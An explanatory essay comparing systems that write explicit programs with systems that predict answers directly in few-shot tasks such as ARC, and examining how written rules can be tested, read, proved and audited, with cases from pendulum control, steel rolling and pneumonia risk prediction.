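# Explicit rules and direct predictions: what can be checked, and at what cost

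## What is the difference between writing a rule and predicting an answer directly?

Few-shot learning is the problem of working out how outputs depend on inputs from only a few examples. For instance, a spreadsheet user might type "jan" beside "January" and "feb" beside "February", then want the computer to fill in the rest of the column. Some systems write a rule, usually a short program, and run it on each new input. Others predict each new output directly from the examples. Either kind may fill the column correctly, but when a system writes a rule, people can read the rule, run it on other inputs and sometimes prove it correct. The argument that rule-writing is the safer design is based on this difference.

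Much of the evidence about writing rules and predicting answers directly comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, has a few pairs of coloured grids (the demonstrations) and a new input grid. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must produce the output for the new input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the technical report of a competition built on the puzzles, gives a median of three demonstrations per task and a limit of two attempts per test input. An attempt succeeds only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are correct.

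The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, and they draw on notions that small children already have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. They look like pictures, but Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, prefer to think of ARC as a programming test, because the computer has to map one array of numbers to another.

ARC-AGI has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of 1,000 tasks. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in a task and aims to resist brute-force search through possible programs (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with turn-based environments, similar to small video games, that give the player no instructions or stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). This version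 poses a different problem because it has no demonstrations to generalise from, so the comparison between systems that write a rule and systems that predict an answer directly applies mostly to the first two versions.

### Two routes from examples to answer

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines both approaches in the same notation. The demonstrations have input grids `x_train` and output grids `y_train`. The new input is `x_test`, and the unknown answer is `y_test`.

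A rule-writing system first finds a function `f` such that `f(x_train) = y_train`, then answers with `f(x_test)`. This method is called *induction*.

*Transduction* means modelling the probability distribution `t(y_test | x_train, y_train, x_test)`, which assigns a probability to every possible output grid given the demonstrations and the new input. A system that does this is a direct predictor. It returns the most probable grid it can find, without writing a rule `f`.

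Li and colleagues built both systems from the same neural network, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, and trained both on the same artificially generated puzzles. One copy learned to write Python programs and the other learned to write grids. Both systems generate text in the same way, and their procedures differ only in what happens to that text afterward.

In the rule-writing system, the network reads the task and writes many candidate programs, up to some budget. A Python interpreter then runs each candidate on the demonstration inputs, and the system discards any program whose output differs from the demonstration's in even one case. This step is the example check. The system runs the surviving programs on the new input and either picks one survivor at random or, in the larger experiments, takes the output that most survivors agree on. When no program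 survives, Li and colleagues' combined system uses the direct predictor's answer.

The direct predictor writes the answer grid row by row, with one token (the unit in which language models read and write) for each cell. Each cell's probability depends on the demonstrations, the new input and the cells already written, and the probability of the whole grid is the product of the cell probabilities. A network that got each cell right 99% of the time, independently, would get a whole 20-cell grid right about 82% of the time and a whole 900-cell grid right about once in 8,500 attempts. Real predictors are much more certain than that about most cells, many of which only repeat the background. Still, a direct answer gets longer as the grid grows, while a program can stay the same length.

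Many direct predictors also use test-time training, which means they briefly retrain on a task's demonstrations before answering. This produces a slightly different network for each task, but no written rule. Whatever the network learned about the task is stored in its numerical weights.

### The bar task

An invented puzzle illustrates the difference. Each input has two or three upright bars, and the output keeps one of them. Digits stand for colours and dots for the black background.

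```
Demonstration 1           Demonstration 2           Demonstration 3
input       output        input       output        input       output
2 . . . .   2 . . . .     . . . . .   . . . . .     . . . . .   . . . . .
2 . . . .   2 . . . .     . 6 . . .   . 6 . . .     . . . . .   . . . . .
2 . 3 . .   2 . . . .     . 6 . 8 .   . 6 . . .     . 3 . . .   . 3 . . .
2 . 3 . 4   2 . . . .     . 6 . 8 .   . 6 . . .     . 3 . 1 .   . 3 . . .
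```

In all three demonstrations the surviving bar is the tallest. It is also the one furthest to the left. Here are two programs that a rule-writing system might come up with:

```
def keep_tallest(grid):
    bar = max(find_bars(grid), key=height)
    return draw_only(bar, grid)

def keep_leftmost(grid):
    bar = min(find_bars(grid), key=left_edge)
    return draw_only(bar, grid)
```

The helper `find_bars` lists the bars in a grid, and `draw_only` erases everything except the chosen bar. (Li and colleagues also gave their models a library of ready-made routines, including some for extracting objects.) The programs differ only in the middle line, which chooses the tallest bar in the first program and the bar with the smallest column number in the second.

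Both programs reproduce every demonstration, so both pass the example check. The new input separates them:

```
new input     keep_tallest   keep_leftmost
. . . . .     . . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . 7     . . . . 7      . . . . .
5 . . . 7     . . . . 7      5 . . . .
5 . 1 . 7     . . . . 7      5 . . . .
```

At most one of these outputs is the one the puzzle's author intended, and the three demonstrations don't determine which. Other rules also pass the check. For example, "keep the colour that fills the most cells" gives the same output as `keep_tallest` on the new input, but the two rules would differ if a shorter, wider bar filled the most cells. Under ARC's two-attempt rule, a system could submit both grids, which would help its score but not show which rule is right.

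Coincidences like this turn up in real test sets. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked commercial models to state their rules for ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the ARC format. One task showed several objects, and the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest shapes, with ties broken by the number that encodes each colour. That rule fits the demonstrations, but the grid Gemini gave with it was wrong. Beger and colleagues use the label "correct-unintended" for rules that fit the demonstrations but miss the idea behind the task.

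Given the bar task, a direct predictor would return only a grid. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it gave probability 0.55 to the grid with the 7-coloured bar, 0.35 to the grid with the 5-coloured bar, and 0.10 to all other grids combined, including nonsensical ones such as a bar with a missing cell. It would return the 7-coloured bar, as `keep_tallest` does. But "keep the rightmost bar" and "keep the bar with the highest colour number" would also give that grid. Both rules contradict the demonstrations, so a program implementing either would fail the example check. The direct predictor's answer can't be checked this way because it comes without a program `f` to run on the demonstration inputs.

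### Systems in between

Many systems fit neither description neatly. According to ARC Prize, the 2024 entry by Jeremy Berman, an entrepreneur who has twice led the public ARC rankings, had a language model generate many Python functions for each task. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes his next entry, which used English instead of Python. For the bar task, an English rule might be "keep only the tallest bar and erase the rest". People who would struggle with `key=height` can read that, but Python's interpreter cannot run it. A language model has to read the sentence and write out the grid, and it may make a mistake or fill a gap in the wording in its own way. For instance, the sentence doesn't specify what to do when two bars tie for tallest. A Python program leaves no such choice to the interpreter, even if its author never thought about ties.

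Reasoning models are harder to classify because they produce a long text of working before they write the answer grid. The working may contain candidate rules, tests of those rules on the demonstrations and changes of approach, all in ordinary language. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* suggested that the model's core mechanism was "natural language program search and execution within token space", but presented this as speculation because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. If the suggestion is right, o3 both writes rules and applies them by generating text. Some reasoning models can also run Python while working, but they may still type out the final grid themselves, so the code they ran may not have determined it.

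Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to return a rule in words with each output grid, then judged by hand whether the rule described the grid. When the models received the puzzles as text, rule and grid agreed in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude, leaving out answers with an unclear rule or an unusable grid. The rules and grids were therefore usually consistent, but this doesn't show that the rules produced the grids, since a model could produce a grid first and then describe it. Beger and colleagues treat the rules as reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning but say they are not guaranteed to be faithful to it.

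*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), then asks for the value at 10. Bob answers 100. Alice can keep testing him with larger and more unusual numbers and never be sure that he has the exact function. Kant argues that she can stop asking if Bob tells her that P(x) = x². This is true if Alice uses the formula to compute the squares herself. If she still relies on Bob's answers, the formula is only his account of how he gets them, and she can't be sure that they match it.

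Some systems adapt to each task at length but still write nothing a person can read. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, revises an internal numerical state over and over before it gives its answer grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this recursive latent refinement. It takes a good deal of computation per puzzle, all of it on numbers that have no agreed meaning outside the network.

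We can be certain that a written rule produced an answer only if an interpreter ran the rule as a program. The interpreter does exactly what the code specifies, every time. This guarantee doesn't extend to English comments, which the interpreter skips, so a function whose comment reads "keep the tallest bar" may keep the leftmost one. It also doesn't explain why the network wrote this program and not another. In a system with a fallback, the guarantee applies only to answers that came from a program, so someone has to record which ones did.

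### "Program induction" used to mean the opposite

The literature uses conflicting terms for these ideas. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of network on text-editing problems from Microsoft Excel, such as turning "January" into "jan". In the first, called *neural program synthesis*, the network wrote a program in a small special-purpose language, and the computer then ran it. The program for this example is `ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1,3))`, which takes the first three letters and puts them in lower case. In the second, called *neural program induction*, the network produced the output text directly, and the program existed only as a "latent" representation inside the network. Kant's survey uses the terms the same way and defines program induction as learning to mimic a program without returning it.

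In current ARC research, "induction" means writing the program out. The *ARC Prize 2024* report describes this approach under the heading "program synthesis, or 'induction'". RobustFill contrasted the same approach with induction, and its induction network would now count as transduction. The newer usage follows an older distinction in statistics between methods that first fit a function to the data, such as linear regression, and methods that predict by comparing new cases with the data directly.

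Papers use "induction" in different senses, so two reports of the same result can seem to conflict. Li and colleagues write that Devlin and colleagues found induction superior, while the abstract of Devlin and colleagues' paper, *RobustFill*, reports that the synthesis model outperformed the induction model. Both mean that the network that wrote programs did better on those Excel problems. "Program synthesis" is the safer phrase to search for because it has always meant writing a program.

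## What can be checked in a written rule that cannot be checked in a bare answer?

In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues trained a neural "proposer" to suggest sets of rewriting rules for small artificial languages, in which some made-up words stand for colours and others for ways of repeating or rearranging them. An ordinary program, the symbolic "checker", ran each proposed set on the example phrases, and the search went on until a set reproduced every example or time ran out. The checker can catch a bad rule set, and because a rule set is a program, a person can take a faulty one apart to see what went wrong. Nye and colleagues conjecture that this could make such systems safer and more secure in industrial or consumer use, though their experiments measured only accuracy.

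In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, propose using neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run them. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can follow the slope of the error and improve the weights step by step. Someone searching directly for a Python program has no slope to follow and must choose among exponentially many separate candidates. Once training is over, the network no longer has this advantage, and ordinary software could carry out the same computation.

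Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI systems turn what neural networks learn into code, then prove that the code meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Proving this by computer is called *formal verification*. Powerful hardware would run only code that has such a proof. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

Both proposals depend on what people can do with a rule. The bar task shows what they can do with one, and how much of that they can also do with a direct predictor.

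### Six checks on the bar task

Both `keep_tallest` and `keep_leftmost` pass the example check, which takes the least work of the six. The same check rules out "keep the rightmost bar" without any human judgment. Nye and colleagues measured how much such a check improves accuracy. On a test with 14 example phrases, their full system translated 98.75% of new phrases correctly. A version without the check, which returned the network's most likely rule set, scored 37.5%, and a direct predictor trained on similar problems scored 25%. On SCAN, a larger collection of commands such as "walk left twice", the system with the check scored 100% on all four versions of the test, while the one without it never scored above 13.3%.

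A tester can get evidence about a direct predictor by hiding each demonstration in turn, giving the predictor the other two, and checking whether it gets the hidden output right. Nye and colleagues' claim that a direct predictor's answer offers no way to check consistency with the examples is therefore a little too strong. But each trial tests the predictor with two demonstrations, while the final answer comes from three. With test-time training, the weights also differ between trials. In the rule-writing system, by contrast, the text that reproduced the demonstrations also produces the answer.

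A reader can also run the rule on invented inputs, which takes a few seconds. None of the demonstrations includes a tie for tallest or a grid with no bars. Python's `max` returns the first of several equal items, so on a tie `keep_tallest` keeps whichever tied bar `find_bars` lists first. On an empty grid it stops with an error.

Direct predictors can also be tested fairly well this way, since a tester can give one any grid and look at the output. Each query requires a full run of the network, and if the system samples its answers, the same grid may produce different ones. Otherwise, the main difficulty with both designs is that nobody has written down the right answer for an invented input. Testers get around this by checking relations between answers. If every 7 in the new input becomes a 9, the output should change in the same way and in no other, and this test applies to a network as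 readily as to a program. With programs, a computer can also run two surviving rules on thousands of random grids until it finds one where they disagree, and then a person can say which output the task intended.

The third check is to read the rule. From `key=height` and `key=left_edge`, a reader can see which property each program uses without running anything. A direct predictor's explanation in words is no substitute, since it may not describe how the predictor got its answer. However, people catch faults by reading less reliably than this example suggests.

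Next comes proof. The largest ARC grids can take 10^900 forms, so testing will never cover them all. Consider this property:

> A. Every cell of the output either matches the input or is black.

Because `draw_only` erases and never adds, A holds for every input, whichever bar the program chose. The proof needs only that one helper, and it works equally well for `keep_tallest` and `keep_leftmost`. Now take a stronger property:

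> B. No bar in the input is taller than the bar in the output.

`keep_tallest` meets B by the definition of a maximum. `keep_leftmost` does not, because on the puzzle's new input it keeps a bar two cells high and erases one three cells high. B separates the two programs, but whoever wrote B already believed that the puzzle was about height.

Because a neural network is a mathematical function, researchers have also been able to build tools that prove some of its properties. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, tried leading tools of the time on a network that had to keep a physical system safe indefinitely, and found them ineffective. They got around this by writing a program, as described below.

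Fifth, a person can edit the rule. Someone who decides that ties should go to the leftmost bar can change one line, rerun the demonstrations and know that the rest of the program is unchanged. To correct a direct predictor, its owner has to add a demonstration or retrain it, and either may change answers that were already right.

Finally, a rule can serve as a record. Suppose a program like this sorted shipments instead of coloured bars, and someone found a mistake a year later. With the program and the input on file, an investigator could rerun the case, find the line responsible and list every earlier shipment that line affected. An operator can also file a direct predictor's weights, input and random seed, and may be able to regenerate its output exactly, but that record wouldn't show what in the input led to the answer.

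So direct predictors can undergo weaker versions of most of these checks, but they lack a fixed object separate from the model. If the provider retires or retrains the model that wrote `keep_tallest`, the program still does what it did before. Each line also has an exact meaning, so two readers who disagree about a case can settle it by running the code, and a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

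### An adder extracted from a network

In three published cases, machine-written rules went through proof. In the smallest, *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned a network that had learned to add binary numbers into a short program. Tegmark, a co-author, had proposed this kind of conversion with Omohundro, and the paper is a first attempt at it.

The network was recurrent, meaning that it read the two numbers one pair of digits at a time and carried a small set of values, its hidden state, from each step to the next. An automatic search looked for the smallest network that could do the task perfectly, and for addition it settled on a hidden state of just two values. When Michaud and colleagues plotted the hidden states from many additions, the points fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters are enough to encode two bits. Their method tried every way of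 assigning pairs of bits to clusters and kept the assignment that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry. The core of the resulting Python program is two lines long:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

`c` and `d` are the two digits just read, and `b` is the carry from the previous step. The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so the output digit `a` is the last digit of the sum. The new carry is 1 when at least two of `b`, `c` and `d` are 1. This is the addition with carrying taught in school, but in base two.

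To prove the program correct, Michaud and colleagues converted it to Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and added annotations. The important ones are *loop invariants*, statements that must be true before the first pass through the loop and stay true after each pass. For the adder, the invariant is that every output digit so far is right and the carry has the value the earlier digits imply. If each pass preserves this invariant, the result must be right when the loop ends. Dafny confirmed every annotation and confirmed that the output always equals the result of its built-in addition of ten-bit numbers.

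The authors write that this shows the program adds any binary numbers, but the Dafny code fixes the length at ten digits. A computer could test all 1,048,576 possible pairs on both the program and the original network. The proof therefore established little that exhaustive testing could not. A proof would be more useful for longer numbers, because the argument about the loop stays the same while the number of pairs grows to about 1.1 trillion at twenty digits.

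The proof has two other limits. It covers ten-bit addition, which drops the last carry, so 1023 plus 1 is 0. It also applies only to the Dafny version, which Michaud and colleagues made and annotated by hand, and not to the Python program or the network. They hope that others will automate this work.

### A program that overrules a network

Zhu and colleagues worked on controllers, networks that repeatedly observe a physical system and choose an action. Their running example is a pendulum balanced upright. Its state is an angle η and an angular velocity ω. Both start within 20 degrees of zero, and the pendulum counts as unsafe once either reaches 90.

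A search used the trained network as an oracle. It ran candidate programs in simulation, compared their actions with the network's, penalised any visit to an unsafe state, and adjusted the program to match the network more closely. For the pendulum, the search produced a one-line program that sets the action to −12.05η − 5.87ω. If the pendulum leans to the right and is moving further right, the program pushes left, and it pushes harder the further the pendulum leans.

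The proof uses a function E, called a barrier certificate, that assigns a number to every state. Zhu and colleagues required three things of it:

- E is above zero in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or below in every starting state.
- E never rises when the program acts and the system moves to its next state.

With a suitable E, a pendulum that starts in a state where E is at or below zero stays in such states, so it can never reach an unsafe one. The software searched for E among polynomials of limited degree. If it found none, it shrank the range of starting states, looked for a separate program for that smaller range, and joined the programs with if-statements.

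Zhu and colleagues point out that a proof about the program does not apply to the network it imitates, since the network may behave in ways the simpler program does not capture. They therefore ran both. The network chooses an action, and a monitor predicts the next state. If that state would fall outside the region certified as safe, the program's action replaces the network's.

A test of this narrowed the safe range to 30 degrees, as a vehicle that must not swing much might require, and left the network unchanged. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network entered the unsafe region 41 times without the program and never with it. The program intervened in only 414 of the 5 million decisions.

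The guarantee applies to simplified equations of the pendulum's motion, which Zhu and colleagues advanced in discrete time steps while allowing for bounded random disturbances. They note that discrete steps can be a poor approximation for some systems. The guarantee covers a real pendulum to the extent that it stays within those assumptions.

### An audit of 174 control rules

The third case is closer to how people might use such systems. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write Python rules for rolling hot steel. A mill thins a heated slab over several passes, and before each pass the rule sets how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The model wrote a rule, received detailed scores from a physics simulator, and tried again. Of the many rules this produced, 174 went through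 an automatic audit.

The audit has five layers. For the highest-scoring rule, it came out like this:

| Layer | What it does | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Looks for forbidden operations, unguarded divisions, missing return values and similar faults, without running the code | 29 | 27 passed, 2 warnings |
| Interval analysis | Carries the range of each input through the arithmetic to bound the outputs | 9 | 8 passed, 1 warning |
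| Domain specifications | States 11 requirements for the layers below, such as never cutting the slab thinner than its target | none of its own | |
| Z3 solver | Tries to prove the requirements for all inputs within set ranges | 10 | 3 proved, 7 passed on to testing |
| Property-based testing | Runs the rule on 207 inputs, 200 of them random | 17 | 17 passed |

In total, 62 of the 65 checks passed, with no errors. The 62 include the seven requirements that Z3 did not settle and that were tested instead, so not all 62 passes are proofs.

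Z3 is an automatic theorem prover. To test a rule for some property, the audit translates the rule into logic and uses Z3 to search for an input that breaks the property. Z3 either returns such an input or proves that none exists, in which case the property holds throughout the permitted ranges. For all 174 rules, Z3 proved the three safety requirements: the rule never overshoots the target thickness, exceeds the mill's limit for one pass, or specifies a negative cut. It proved for 98 rules that finer grain in the steel never shortens the wait, and for 45 that higher force never raises the speed. It found counterexamples to the speed requirement for two rules.

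The unanimous result on safety reflects the design of the simulator's mask more than the quality of the rules. The mask lists the cuts a rule may make on a given pass, and it already excludes any cut that would overshoot or exceed the limit. Z3 proved that every cut the mask allows is safe. It did not prove that a given rule picks a cut from the mask, because every rule chose its cut through array operations that the translator couldn't handle. The audit tests whether rules stay within the mask on sampled inputs, and the simulator enforces the mask in any case.

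The requirements also covered only the rule's actions, not the force and torque those actions produce in the mill. In 81 simulated jobs, the best rule scored better overall than a simple hand-written rule, but it exceeded force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written rule.

Siboni and colleagues then tried the rules on 42 unfamiliar jobs, and the best one failed to finish five of them. In one job, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm and got as far as 5.400015 mm. That left 3.400015 mm to remove, which was 0.000015 mm more than the mask allowed. The rule makes its finishing cut only when the remainder fits within the mask, so it used another branch, which returned a cut of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores cuts below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness didn't change, and the rule kept returning the same cut until the job ran out of passes.

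None of the 11 requirements could catch a rule that removes nothing, because such a rule never overshoots. It would have been caught by one more requirement, that the rule output a cut of at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm cut.

The written form helped here only after the failure, when Siboni and colleagues could trace the stall to particular lines and give its exact arithmetic. They also found, by reading the program, that a branch labelled "conservative" could never run. They did not compare the rules with neural controllers, so the case doesn't show whether the written rules were safer, or by how much.

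### Why the checker matters more than the author

Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing who the stranger is or how they found the factors. Formal proofs can also be checked without knowing how they were found. Finding a proof may mean searching an exponentially large space, but checking one is routine. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, whose checker is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

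Tegmark and Omohundro are willing to let an untrusted AI system write both a program and its proof, because the proof-checker will reject a false proof no matter who wrote it. The idea descends from *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. In his scheme, software comes with a proof that it meets the recipient's requirements, and the recipient checks the proof before running the software. Tegmark and Omohundro's one firm restriction is that AI must not write the proof-checker.

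Running a rule on its demonstrations has the same advantage on a smaller scale, because the interpreter produces the same outputs from the same code whether a careful programmer or an unreliable network wrote it.

A check on a rule is only as reliable as the program that does the checking. When Siboni and colleagues first ran their steel audit on all the rules, it reported several false results. If the program that translated rules into logic couldn't translate a line, it went on using the variable's old value. For the best rule, this left the size of the cut fixed at zero. A constant never gets smaller, so Z3 proved that the rule never takes a smaller cut from a thicker slab. In fact, with a 5 mm target, the rule gives a cut of 2.0 mm for a slab 7.00 mm thick and 0.7 mm for a slab 7.05 mm thick. The 0.7 mm cut is too small for the simulator to carry out.

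The same flaw produced proofs of that property for 63 rules, and none of those proofs held after the flaw was fixed. The 207 test inputs also missed the best rule's violation. Elsewhere, the audit compared a formula with itself and so proved one requirement for all 174 rules. The corrected version could prove it for only 98. Badly constructed test inputs also made 22 sound rules look unsafe.

The false proofs came from faults in the code that prepared the questions for Z3, not in Z3's own logic. A 300-line proof checker is small enough for many people to examine, but a translator from Python into logic is bigger and has more places where an error could go unnoticed. Siboni and colleagues conclude that "verification tools for generated code need tests of their own". They also suggest running the audit inside the search, so that it rejects unsafe rules as the model writes them. If the audit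 is faulty, this could make things worse, because the search would tend to keep unsafe rules that the audit wrongly passes.

### Someone has to write the specification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong or leaves something out, the proof is still valid, but the program can do harm.

In the bar task, a program that returns an entirely black grid satisfies property A, because A allows any cell to turn black. The steel rule's stall in simulation is the same kind of failure. Usually the remedy is to add another requirement, but it is hard to know which one before something goes wrong. The extra requirement for the steel mill looks obvious now, but Siboni and colleagues had carefully written 11 requirements and recommended this one only after a rule had stalled.

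Few-shot tasks have a further problem, because a complete specification of the bar task would state which bar to keep, which is what the system is trying to work out. For puzzles like these, proof can establish side conditions, such as A, but not that the rule is the intended one. The adder and the pendulum could be specified in advance. People already knew what addition is, and "doesn't fall over" is easy to state, even though the method of achieving it was still in question.

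Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that some requirements are much harder to write than others. They suggest starting with well-defined problems, such as proving that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct".

### Objections to the wider programme

Criticism of the proposal to make AI systems provably safe is not limited to specifications. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that verification works by deduction over fully specified rules and symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. It adds that even with such rules, it would be hard for software to get models and data about starting conditions accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the real world.

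A proof about a program can cover the whole task when the task consists only of symbols, as with a puzzle grid or a spreadsheet column. When a rule moves steel or balances a pendulum, the proof covers only a model of the physical system. Tegmark and Omohundro had listed this gap among their open research problems a year earlier. They suggest treating physical systems as approximate computations, bounding the approximation error, and including that bound in the guarantee. Dickson's objection stands until someone does this for systems more complicated than a pendulum.

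Zac Hatfield-Dodds is more dismissive of the biological part of the plan, in which Tegmark and Omohundro imagine design software that would produce a molecule only with proof that it is safe for people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he likens what proposals in biology ask for to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because we know so little about what much human RNA does. He favours using AI to build formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks anyone who tried to build it in place of generally capable AI would be outcompeted.

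Tegmark and Omohundro answer the worry about competition by arguing that verified code needn't be slower or weaker than the network it replaces, since the network's advantage lay in learning. The evidence for this is thin so far. Michaud and colleagues tried their extraction method on 62 small tasks, all of which a network had learned perfectly, and got a correct program for 32. They leave extending the method to much larger networks to future work. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI system may have to be at about the human level before it can write out everything it knows as code. Some researchers think that would be too late.

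Their claim that proof is the *only* path to safety also rests on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in all models has a proof. The argument is that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. But people rarely know that no proof exists, usually only that nobody has found one. A system can be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety is far too long for anyone to discover. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, especially against a determined attacker, but it doesn't show that every unproved system is unsafe.

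### What the argument needs

Much of the safety argument withstands these objections if we limit it to the claim that a written rule allows checks that a bare answer does not, and that these checks make harmful mistakes rarer. For this to be true of a particular system, five conditions must hold.

1. A rule that passes its checks is usually right. Nye and colleagues' system needed 50 or more examples before its chance of an error on new phrases fell below 1%, and a typical ARC task has three.
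2. Somebody can read the rule. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, Michaud and colleagues' method produced one program that stores five numbers and adds them up, and another, from a version without its simplifying steps, that shuffles constants such as 198 and 483 between five variables. Both are exact, and a person could follow only one of them with any ease.
3. The system can find the rule at an acceptable cost.
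4. A rule of manageable size exists for the task. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a simple linear rule could get a robot to stand up but not to walk efficiently, which a trained network could do.
5. The rule is what acts, or at least has the last word. In the pendulum experiment the network made nearly every decision, and the guarantee held because the program could overrule it. If Michaud and colleagues' network did the adding while the verified program sat in a file, the proof would protect nobody.

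## When a rule passes its examples and is still wrong, does reading it reveal the fault?

A false positive is a rule that reproduces every demonstration but gives the wrong answer on the new input. At least one of the two programs for the bar task is a false positive, because both reproduce the demonstrations but give different answers on the new input. Li and colleagues tested their own program-writing network on 400 validation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and about 9% of the programs that fit the demonstrations gave the wrong output.

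That figure is a share of programs, and the share of puzzles affected could be quite different. The network wrote up to 2,048 programs per puzzle, so an easy puzzle may have hundreds that pass the examples and a hard one only a few. Suppose one puzzle has 910 passing programs, all correct, and another has 90, all wrong. The false-positive rate is 9%, but a system that answers with a passing program's output gets one of the two puzzles wrong. The figure also excludes puzzles for which no program passed.

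Among the puzzles that had any false positives, about half had more right programs than wrong ones among those that passed the examples, so taking the most common output would give the right answer. In the rest, wrong programs were at least as common as right ones, and a vote may return the wrong grid by a large majority. If the bar task is about height and most of the network's programs keep the leftmost bar, voting won't help. Drawing more programs also gives wrong ones more chances to pass, but the share of puzzles solved still rose almost without interruption as Li and colleagues increased the number.

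The 9% comes from a single small network, and spreadsheet users often give fewer examples than an ARC puzzle does.

### A case the examples left out

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, studied programs that fit the first rows of a table and fail further down. One of their test collections, Playgol, has a task that turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". Here is an invented program that does it:

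```
def state(text):
    return "State: " + text.split()[1].split("(")[0]
```

The program splits the text at the spaces, takes the second piece and drops everything from the bracket onward. It passes the check on the Conger example, but for "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)", another row of the same task, it returns "State: New".

A reader can find this fault in `split()[1]` without running the code, but only by thinking of a two-word state, which the code doesn't mention. Otherwise, the program looks short and sensible.

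In a spreadsheet, though, the other rows are already there, and only their outputs are missing. Lee and colleagues' method, SYNTRA, uses these rows. A language model lists several different ways of doing the task and writes a Python program for each. SYNTRA discards the programs that fail the examples, runs the rest on all the other rows, and merges any that give identical outputs on every row. It then picks a row where the programs' outputs differ and has a second language model choose the output it judges right. SYNTRA discards the programs that gave a different output and repeats the process until one set of outputs is left.

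The choice of row matters because each question requires a call to the second model. Suppose six candidates remain, and they split three to three on one row and five to one on another. A question about the first row removes three candidates whatever the answer, while a question about the second may remove only one, so SYNTRA chooses the first.

Lee and colleagues tested this on text editing, Python programming, a one-dimensional version of ARC and a simulated grid world. The largest improvement in task accuracy they report is 196%, nearly a tripling. The method assumes that at least one candidate program is right and that the second model will recognise the right output. That model predicts directly, choosing from a short list, so here direct prediction catches the mistakes of written rules without anyone reading a program.

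The result is also only as general as the rows in the table. Lee and colleagues say they care mainly about accuracy on those rows, not whether the program is correct in general. That is reasonable for a one-off spreadsheet job, but less so for a rule that people will keep applying to new cases.

### The asthma rule

A hospital can test a rule for new patients only against past outcomes, which can be misleading. A well-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home.

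Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was a rule learner, which produced sets of between 90 and 427 rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death". Another was a neural network with about 600 weights.

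Cooper and colleagues measured the fraction of each model's predicted survivors who died. They varied the share of patients each model had to name as survivors from 10% to 60%, and at every level the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another. They considered it a weakness of the neural network that people could not easily inspect what it had learned or add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

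In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Cooper's co-author Rich Caruana, with Lou and colleagues, reports that the rule learner had concluded from one of the project's datasets that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In fact, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. Hospitals knew this and usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule summarized the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have sent asthmatic patients away without the care that had lowered their death rate.

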